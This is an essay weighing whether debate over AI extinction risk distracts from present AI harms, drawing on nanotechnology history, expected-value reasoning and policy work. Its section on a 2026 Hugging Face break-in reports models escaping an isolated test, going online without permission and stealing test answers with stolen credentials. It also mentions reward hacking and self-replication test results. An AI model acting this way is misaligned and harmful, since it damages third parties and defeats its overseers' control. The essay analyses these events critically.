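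Newport thinks talk of superintelligence most affects the people building AI. If they believe humanity's fate depends on them winning a race, they will care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's hacking tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. If he is right, the debate can make present harms worse even when the public is neither distracted nor in despair.

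### How an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a similar problem before most people had heard of AI risk. In *If and Then* (2007), he discussed the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that people would begin a sentence with a possible technology ("if") and move on to a consequence that demanded attention now ("then"), by which point they were treating the technology as inevitable.

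One of his examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if scientists could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But it doesn't follow that anyone who now doubts the research is complicit in murder, because that assumes the research will succeed.

Extrapolation can have the same effect. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute through a brain–computer interface in 2002, and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The minutes forecast that, at that rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no trend led from spelling out letters by concentrating to communicating thoughts. The forecast was wrong, but in 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at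 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These implants decoded attempts to speak, so Nordmann was right that they would not read thoughts. But someone who had dismissed the forecast as fantasy would have been unprepared for a technology that came fairly close to it three years after the predicted date.

Nordmann's main complaint was a version of the distraction hypothesis: ethical concern is scarce, and people were wasting it on incredible futures. He also touched on futility. He criticised a *Guardian* article with a headline about there being no stop button for human re-engineering, because it presented future technology as an irresistible force of nature when it depends on what societies invest in and adopt. People might also give up if they have too much to prepare for. According to *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann said that as a citizen he was "overtaxed"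 if he had to prepare for everything that the laws of nature permit.

He did not object to all concern about the future. He wrote that by 2007 people had satisfied themselves that global warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and had started looking for ways to slow it. He contrasted this with Nick Bostrom's argument that people should consider that human-level AI might exist within 50 years, since nobody could be sure it was impossible. Bostrom had few machines to point to then. People who worry about AI now can point to what current models have done, so their case is closer to the one about warming than it was in 2007.

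Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's critique to AI by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and concluded that the futures described "can neither be proven or disproven" and that we can judge only how plausible they are. But nobody can prove whether there will be a nuclear war this century, and governments still take precautions against one. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their review omits much of it.

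The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would get no guidance on where their work might lead, and ethicists could not address some of the most important questions in their field. She thought ethicists should concentrate on the issues where they could do the most good, whether or not those issues were current or likely. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives is as bad on average as the certain loss of 100, so an unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a smaller harm that is already happening.

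Roache is right that improbability alone is no reason to ignore something. But the calculation needs a probability, and Nordmann's complaint was that people move from "possible" to "likely" without evidence. If someone made up the 1%, there is no evidence for the answer of 100 either.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead, but only about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. He warns that ethicists who consider only the worst outcomes will have no advice for the more likely worlds in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly.

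### The case of grey goo

Nanotechnology had its own extinction story. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could copy themselves using the materials around them. If they escaped and kept multiplying, they might consume all life on Earth, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the danger to a wide audience in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of such machines, in 2002. CBHD's *Sci-Fi & Tech Assessment* (2016) recounts that critics including Nordmann held that stories like these displaced the real issues. One real issue was that companies were already putting nanoparticles in sunscreens when toxicologists knew little about what some kinds did inside the body.

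In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. The timing suggests that the headlines helped prompt the inquiry, but the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, had already called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, partly because they might be toxic. Charles later wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

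The two academies saw no evidence in their July 2004 report that self-replicating machines would exist in the foreseeable future, and they discussed grey goo mainly in an annex. Their safety recommendations were largely about particles that companies were already making. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. They also wanted a scientific committee to assess nanoparticles before companies used them in products such as cosmetics, and wanted ingredient lists to include them. The European Union has required such labels on cosmetics since 2013.

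So grey goo did not persuade the government that action was pointless or stop the inquiry from looking at present risks. It may have helped to get those risks examined, although Nordmann would probably credit the toxicology. The government was slower to fund research. In 2007 its advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, criticised its lack of progress in studying whether nanomaterials were toxic.

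The academies could set grey goo aside because few experts thought it was close. An inquiry into AI would find it harder to set extinction aside, because AI researchers disagree about it and some of those who build the most capable systems are among the most worried.

### Deciding without knowing the long-run effects

Suppose that a law requiring employers to check their hiring software for bias has a known benefit of 10. It will also affect the distant future in some way that nobody can foresee. Compared with doing nothing, this far effect is equally likely to be +1,000 or -1,000. The law's expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

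10 + (0.5 × 1,000) + (0.5 × -1,000) = 10

The unknown effect is a hundred times larger than the known one, but its two possibilities cancel out, so the law is still worth passing. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to stop. Voting against the law would not let a cautious legislator avoid the risk of -1,000, because the future is just as unknown without the law.

The far effects cancel out only if the good and bad ones are equally likely, or very nearly so. If the probability of the good far effect is *p*, the expected value is 2,000*p* - 990. This is zero when *p* is 49.5% and negative below that, so a shift of half a percentage point from even odds is enough to offset the known benefit.

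The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about long-run effects. With the first kind, you have no more reason to expect good results than bad ones, so the possibilities cancel. For example, helping someone across the road may change whom they meet and so, centuries later, who is born. With the second kind, which Greaves calls "complex cluelessness", you have reasons to expect both good and bad results and no clear way to weigh them. The hiring law might get AI companies used to outside checks, which could make later, more powerful systems safer. It might also convince voters that the government has AI under control when it does not.

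Someone in this position may be able to say only that *p* is between 45% and 55%. The expected value of the law is then between -90 and +110, and they cannot tell whether passing it would do more good than harm. This is a much better argument for paralysis than plain ignorance, but it undermines the case for inaction just as much. Compared with passing the law, doing nothing is worth between -110 and +90, so a legislator who cannot justify voting for the law on these grounds cannot justify voting against it either. They could instead go by the benefit they can foresee, although philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

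Even if extinction were certain, some present measures would still be worth taking. Suppose a law would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years, but everyone will die after five. The law would still do 5 units of good. If it cost 6 units to set up, it would no longer be worth passing, so certain extinction is a reason to prefer measures that bring benefits quickly. If the chance of extinction after five years were only 10%, the expected benefit would be 9.5 units, and the law would easily be worth its cost. People may still conclude from a 10% chance of extinction that nothing matters, but they would be mistaken.

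### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can know a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though they cannot know how, and they consider the outcome the most important thing to know. They are applying Yudkowsky's point about the weak chess player to human extinction.

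The comparison works for chess because everyone knows what the stronger player is trying to do. If the stronger player were trying to lose, their strength would be a reason to bet on the weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human survival. They argue that companies can't choose exactly what the AI systems they train end up wanting, and they share Bostrom's view that almost any aim could make a superintelligence deadly. The starting position also matters in chess. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, and a superintelligence might likewise start at a disadvantage, with no factories or army of its own.

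If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can know that they would lose to a superintelligence. That seems a better reason for despair than not knowing what it would do. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that stops anyone from building one, and they take hope from how countries have so far avoided nuclear war. So two of the most pessimistic people in the debate deny that superintelligence is inevitable. Their readers may be harder to convince, since someone could accept that everyone will die if anyone builds it and still doubt that governments can stop everyone from trying.

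## The view that the debate helps set priorities and brings policy attention

People can think extinction is worth discussing without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that it will happen. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks a small chance of it is reason enough. Others defend the debate by arguing that it doesn't compete with concern about present harms, or that complaints about distraction are really about which group gets listened to.

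### Big bang, low bar

Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar", which he wanted to be as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

An emergency department keeps in many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, and infers that the two sides of the AI debate carry different burdens of proof. Someone who warns of extinction has to show only that the chance isn't negligible, while someone who wants to drop the subject has to show that it is negligible. He thought the editors of *Nature* had come nowhere near showing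 this, and called their dismissal "little short of reckless".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers later said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

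Price admits that Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet designed a superintelligence. AI experts also disagree with one another, so a minister told to "listen to the experts" wouldn't know which ones to listen to. Price would reply that when the bar is this low, serious disagreement among experts is enough to meet it.

He offers commercial aviation as a rough guide to how low the threshold should be. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. But that rate is per flight, and it is unclear whether the equivalent unit for AI would be a new model, a year of research or the whole enterprise. The figure also concerns how much risk to accept, but deciding whether the debate is worth having requires knowing how likely extinction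 must be before it is worth paying someone to investigate.

### What probability the argument needs

The British government already spends £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. That is about £1 for each of the United Kingdom's roughly 70 million people. When British officials decide on things like road improvements, they value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the institute's annual budget equals the value they place on preventing about 33 deaths.

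70 million × £2 million = £140 trillion

£66 million ÷ £140 trillion = about 1 in 2.1 million

A year of the institute's work is worth its cost if it lowers the chance that everyone in the country dies by at least 1 in 2.1 million. If the work removes a thousandth of the risk, the probability of extinction must be at least 1 in 2,100, or about 0.05%, to justify the cost. If it removes a hundred-thousandth, the probability must be nearly 5%. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, the cost isn't justified however likely extinction is. The stakes argument therefore needs an estimate of how much the work reduces the risk as well as a probability of extinction, but people who make the argument usually discuss only the probability.

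The calculation leaves out foreigners, people not yet born and anything else the institute does. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should leave out people not yet born. They say counting them would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They think protecting living people is reason enough to act. From published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that 1% comes from one philosopher's judgement that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

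An institute that studies the danger is cheap, but reducing the danger might be expensive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) pointed out that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000. He built a model in which AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years and spending could remove up to half of that risk. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

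That recommendation does not fit Jones's figures. Ten years of such spending would cost each American about $134,000, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Jones also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. That would cost $85,000 per person, so it would be worth doing only if the risk were at least 3.4%. Even by Jones's accounting, the best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

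Economists have also asked when it would be worth building such a technology. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner found that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, this would not justify a one-off risk of extinction above 0.28%. But Jones had earlier found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. These results are too sensitive to the models' assumptions for governments to use them to decide how much to spend, but they do support Price's more modest claim that a risk of even a few tenths of a percent is worth investigating.

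### Could any imagined catastrophe qualify?

The night before the *Challenger* launch, a NASA manager sarcastically asked the Thiokol engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price recognises a reasonable objection behind the sarcasm, which is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

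The judge Richard Posner came close to doing this with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of this each year for ten years, or 1 in a million in total. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting for delay, which made the expected loss $500 million. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its other costs at $1.7 billion. The net gain of $400 million was smaller than the expected loss, so the collider failed the cost-benefit test.

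In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson showed that Posner's result was arbitrary because it depended on the price he chose for a human life. Posner had taken the value of the research "out of the air" and priced a life at $50,000. Johnson suggested $35,000, which was no less defensible. With everything else unchanged, the expected loss falls to $350 million and the collider passes. At $5 million a life, roughly the value that workers place on their own lives, the expected loss is $50 billion.

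Price gives two replies to the general objection: people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and the probabilities that experts give for AI are in any case "very far from tiny". The second reply is better because a 5% risk of extinction matters even without assigning extinction an enormous negative value. Physicists could also point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, whereas there is no comparable record for superintelligence. But the second reply gives people an incentive to claim high probabilities, so it depends on experts being honest and well calibrated.

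Many other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also meet a low bar for investigation. Price's argument supports investigating extinction from AI, but not making it the top priority. Nor does it require anyone to stop working on present harms, and Price wants researchers to work on both.

### When one worry competes with another

Even if extinction risk deserves attention, focusing on it could draw attention away from present harms. The blogger Scott Alexander addressed this problem in July 2021, after the economist Daron Acemoglu told readers of *The Washington Post* to worry about what AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence." In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander replied that nobody says that because climate change is already causing hurricanes, it can't cause famine in 2100.

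Some readers thought Acemoglu had meant that public interest in AI is limited. Alexander answered them the next day, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, by applying the same argument to other subjects. He argued that it would be odd to tell people to worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. The two concerns are complements, because a story about one makes people readier to believe the other. It would be just as odd to make people choose between worrying about Republican obstruction in Congress and worrying about new Covid variants in poor countries, because these are so unrelated that they compete only in the way that growing grapes and building rockets compete for labour.

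Two of his other pairs are more like the AI debate, because each compares a large future danger with a smaller present one. Nobody says that worry about nuclear war should give way to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia, or that pandemic preparedness distracts from people dying of pneumonia.

The exception he found was money. He recalled an article arguing that funders should support disabled people instead of looking for cures. This made sense to him because an agency with a fixed disability budget has to choose between the two. He thought AI was different, because the money for long-run risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. If they lost interest, he expected them to spend it on other causes, such as preventing pandemics, and not on research on biased algorithms.

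That was reasonable in 2021, but governments now pay for some of this work. The department that funds the AI Security Institute could spend the same £66 million on checking hiring software. By Alexander's reasoning, work on long-run risk and work on current harms are likely to compete for public money.

His test also proves less than he thought. An argument that nobody makes could still be true, and people do make this one about other subjects, as Nordmann did about nanotechnology. For years many climate campaigners disliked talk of adapting to a warmer world because they feared it would weaken the will to cut emissions, and some now say the same about research into reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Everyone in that argument worries about warming but they disagree about the remedy. Two concerns can therefore reinforce each other while people are deciding what to worry about, then compete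 once a government has to choose what to do.

Some work addresses both current and long-run AI risks. Alexander gives the example of research into how AI systems reach their decisions, which could help people check a program that advises on parole and might later reveal whether a more capable system was hiding its aims.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, restated the argument in 2025 when the Zurich team published its experiments. He wrote that hearing about a new danger from something doesn't usually make its other dangers seem less frightening. He allowed for exceptions, including limited budgets and political debates in which opponents focus on the least plausible danger and ignore the rest. He also complained that campaigns about AI ethics had made "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that they were hurting the case for preventing extinction. If he is right, one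 cause does hinder the other, but in the opposite direction from the one Buolamwini described.

### A contest over status

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed in 2023 that the distraction complaint makes no sense if taken literally, but thought Alexander had not been cynical enough about why people make it. He offered American drug policy as a case where the same complaint would sound natural. Someone on the left might well say that fighting drug cartels distracts from methadone clinics and reducing poverty. People who want to send troops oppose people who want to open clinics on almost everything. By contrast, the people who campaign against police corruption are mostly the same people who campaign against police incompetence, so neither cause threatens the other.

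Byrnes suspects that AI is more like drug policy. If governments act to prevent extinction, they imply that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong. Broadcasters then invite the first group back, and audiences trust them on other questions about AI, including how much bias matters. Byrnes doesn't claim that anybody reasons this way consciously.

The critics have some grounds for this fear. In his reply to Acemoglu, Alexander called for the two camps to be allies but admitted that he tends to "put down" much of the research on present harms because it doesn't convince him. If people who think like him gain influence, researchers who study bias can't count on their help.

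A simpler explanation is that many of the critics think extinction by AI is a fantasy, and would call it a distraction from real dangers whoever raised it. Even if Byrnes is right about their motive, the complaint could still be correct.

The critics can accept Alexander's diagnosis and use it in their own argument. Governments consult, appoint and fund people according to their status, so a contest over who sets the agenda is also a contest over resources. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) describes how urgent talk of superintelligence could make AI a matter of national security and move decisions to bodies such as the G7 and the US National Security Council. The civil society groups that have done the most work on AI and civil rights have no seat there. If eight of a committee's ten seats go to specialists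 in loss of control, its report will probably contain little about automated benefit decisions, even if all ten members care about people on benefits. The public could meanwhile be growing more worried about both kinds of danger, as Alexander would expect.

Byrnes advises people who fear extinction from AI never to use that risk as a reason to neglect current harms. Following this advice might make the debate less heated, but it would not add seats in policy discussions.

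### How the debate could lead to policy

Supporters of the debate also say that it gets governments to act on AI, and it could do so in several ways.

Debate about long-run AI risk can make AI a matter for heads of government. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat from superintelligence after meeting company heads, and President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning." A prime minister can order several departments to act and find time for a bill, which a junior technology minister can't. If this attention helps with present harms, governments should produce more laws and orders on bias, fraud or deepfakes after a surge of talk about extinction than they did before. The distraction hypothesis predicts more activity on future models and the same amount or less on everything else.

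The debate can also bring in allies who had little interest in biased algorithms. Byrnes cites a US survey in which Democrats, Republicans and independents differed by no more than six percentage points in their answers about extinction risk. A conservative legislator who fears superintelligence might vote for outside inspection of AI companies, and the inspectors might find faults that hurt job applicants. If this happens, legislators who talk about extinction should support bills on present harms more often than similar colleagues who don't. If they support only bills on frontier AI, the debate has not brought in allies for action on present harms.

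Governments may also set up testing bodies because of concern about extinction and then use them to study other risks. The AI Security Institute tests whether models could evade human control. One of its reports found that the success rate in tests of whether models could copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The same report found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute lists fraud and emotional dependence among its research priorities, and it funds a study of AI companions and their design, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*. Similarly, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report discusses deepfakes alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*.

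So these bodies do study present harms. For the argument to succeed, regulators or companies must also act on the findings, because publishing a statistic about lonely people and chatbots does not by itself protect anyone. It also matters who the testers work with. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it added a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse, and made the Home Office a partner, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The Home Office is also responsible for policing in England and Wales, and police use of face recognition is among the practices critics most want examined. An institute with this partner may be better at investigating criminal uses of AI than government ones.

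### Attention to the wrong remedy

Even if the debate brings AI to governments' attention, they may choose measures that do little for people AI is harming now. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. These covered only "models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so the companies promised nothing about the products they were already selling. Sam Altman proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that year and said it was not meant for what existing models could do. O'Shaughnessy thought Altman had avoided difficult questions about privacy and copyright by talking about systems his company might never build.

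Some of the proposed remedies would also cause harm. If companies needed a licence to train an advanced model, small firms and open-source developers would find it harder to compete with the largest companies. A government that believed superintelligence was imminent might restrict China's access to chips more harshly, and accept a greater risk of conflict, than it otherwise would.

O'Shaughnessy doubted that AI companies could keep up the pace of improvement for long, but they have. This weakens the complaint about the White House commitments, because they covered models stronger than those of mid-2023, and the chatbots people used every day soon met that description. It doesn't weaken the complaint about the licences, which would have burdened small developers from the start.

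## The view that present and long-run risks should be handled together

The line between present and future AI keeps moving, as it did after the White House commitments. Some researchers think drawing this line is itself harmful, because it turns possible allies into rivals and leaves few people looking at the problems in between.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who each ran a research centre at Cambridge, wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019 that it was a mistake to divide "immediate or imminent challenges" from "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quoted both phrases and argued that the near- and long-term labels were muddled.

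### Four questions instead of two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone examined one definition that counts an issue as near-term if society is "grappling with" it today, and as long-term if it arises mainly once AI is much more advanced. This definition mixes timing with the level of technology. A network of face-recognition cameras that kept a government in power for fifty years would count as near-term, although most of the damage would come later. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two labels had led researchers to neglect cases like this, in which current technology has lasting effects.

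They proposed asking about four things separately: how advanced the AI has to be ("capabilities"), how soon society feels the effects ("impacts"), how well people understand the harm ("certainty"), and how large the harm could be ("extremity"). Each is a matter of degree. The table applies these questions to the COMPAS program that scored defendants in Florida, to extinction, and to the swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about.

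| | Biased scores for defendants | Superintelligence kills everyone | Swarm takes over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple statistics are enough | Far beyond current models | Somewhat beyond current models |
| Impacts | Immediate, though a prison sentence can affect a whole life | Permanent, but experts disagree about when | Within 6 to 12 months, on Amodei's estimate |
| Certainty | Fairly high: ProPublica counted the errors, though the maker disputed its analysis | Low: there is no precedent | Moderate: smaller break-ins have happened |
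| Extremity | Severe for thousands of people | Everyone dies | Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |

The old labels work well enough for COMPAS and extinction, which differ greatly on almost every question, but not for the swarm.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also blamed the labels for arguments in which people misunderstood each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom with a survey suggesting that few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. This was a real misunderstanding, but it is only one example, and Etzioni could have misread Bostrom even if he had never thought of the field as two camps.

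Prunkl and Whittlestone listed disagreements that better labels would not settle, including how fast AI will improve and whether people alive now have a stronger claim to help than people not yet born. Some people also doubt that anyone can do useful work on a distant problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

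### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

People who disagree about present and long-run AI risks might still want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people settle on a rule and leave the reasons for it open. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around it, recalled a colleague saying that they all agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

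Stix and Maas recommend the method when action is urgent and the underlying disagreement will not end soon. They thought AI policy met both conditions, and suggested four areas:

- **Publishing research.** Laboratories would consider possible misuse before releasing their work. One supporter might be thinking of fraud against vulnerable people, and another of the eventual release of a much more powerful system.
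- **Military AI.** Campaigners with near and distant worries had already worked together for years on international rules.
- **Disinformation.** A society that can't tell what is true will handle any AI problem badly.
- **Surveillance and manipulation.** Limits on hidden tools for shaping behaviour protect people's privacy now. They might also stop some future government from fixing its values in place for good.

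Stix and Maas also argued that if researchers split and compete for ministers' attention, ministers may start to treat them as interest groups and discount what they all say. They supported this with three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in their account, missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

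Three chosen cases can't show that unity usually works. The British inquiry into nanoparticles was under way during the nanotechnology quarrel and still produced practical recommendations. The missile treaty also suited two governments that wanted to avoid the expense of a race to build defences. The organisers at Asilomar got agreement partly by keeping biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the consensus did little for people mainly concerned about either.

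Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also end debate too early, when more argument would have led both camps to a better policy. They thought the worst result would be agreement on something as vague as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without giving anybody a rule to enforce. They wanted the camps to agree on something more like a certification scheme with named tests.

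### Catastrophe by accumulation

Stix and Maas treat present and long-run risks as separate problems that sometimes have the same solution. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present risks can grow into existential ones. The usual "decisive" story is that a superintelligence appears and abruptly destroys humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh also describes an "accumulative" story, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

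Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made rational public discussion almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

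Harms that could never kill everyone might still matter to someone who cares mainly about extinction, because they could make society less able to recover from a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global blackout in the next decade, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that society would never recover from it. The risk of an unrecoverable collapse is then 0.02%. If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of not recovering to 1 in 100, that risk rises tenfold to 0.2%, even though the blackout is no more likely.

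The doubtful part of the scenario is the claim that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that humanity carried on after earlier civilisations collapsed, but argues that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become a global one, as Covid-19 did. Covid-19 is evidence that trouble spreads fast, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Most economies were growing again within about a year, and the same connections carried vaccines. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody runs them, it remains plausible, but its probability is unknown.

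People who work on present harms may also not welcome this kind of support. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications. If a program wrongly rejects a few hundred tenants without weakening civilisation, someone who cares only about harms adding up to an existential risk has no reason to act, though Buolamwini would say that losing a home is reason enough.

The theory also doesn't remove the competition for resources. Kasirzadeh thinks a decisive catastrophe calls for central control of advanced AI, similar to the system that limits nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulating harms call for many watchdogs, each following one part of society and sharing its data, much as financial regulators look for trouble that could spread between banks. She wants both, so a government following her proposal would have to staff the central system and the watchdogs.

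### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

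Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings set out in OpenAI's later technical report. In late May an OpenAI team had seen models going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The models eventually ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting results by unintended methods, which can teach them to do so again.

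The Hugging Face incident was a present harm, in which intruders got into a company's servers and took private code. It was also a small version of what people who fear superintelligence had predicted, since the models pursued a narrow goal by getting things nobody meant them to have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

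Philip Ball considers the incident a company's security failure. The incident can't settle which description is better, and it doesn't show that a more capable model would kill anyone. But both descriptions lead to much the same repairs: isolating the tests properly and stopping them when an alarm goes off. That is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, connects the break-in to child safety. He argues that cybercrime and child safety are two facets of one problem, which is that companies release systems first and patch them afterwards. Florida was already suing OpenAI over risks to children. The comparison works as a criticism of how companies behave, but the remedies differ, because a better-isolated test would not protect a child who is talking to a chatbot.

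### What "long-run" means if the date is 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

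Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range for an estimate they rely on so heavily. The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved one central estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the most aggressive forecaster in the group gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The dates could move later again, though so far this year the surprises have mostly made them earlier.

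If the group is roughly right, "long-run" no longer describes when the danger would arrive. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. A bill on hiring software introduced today could easily take effect after the first superhuman AI researcher exists. Meanwhile, the effects of a wrong prison sentence or a lost home can last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone's "impacts" question doesn't separate when a harm begins from how long it lasts. The distinction mattered less when most people assumed extinction was far off.

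Forecasts that put the danger only a few years away also remove one of the old moral disagreements, which was about how much to care about a distant danger whose victims do not exist yet. The victims would include the same tenants and defendants whom AI systems treat unfairly now. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the danger is.

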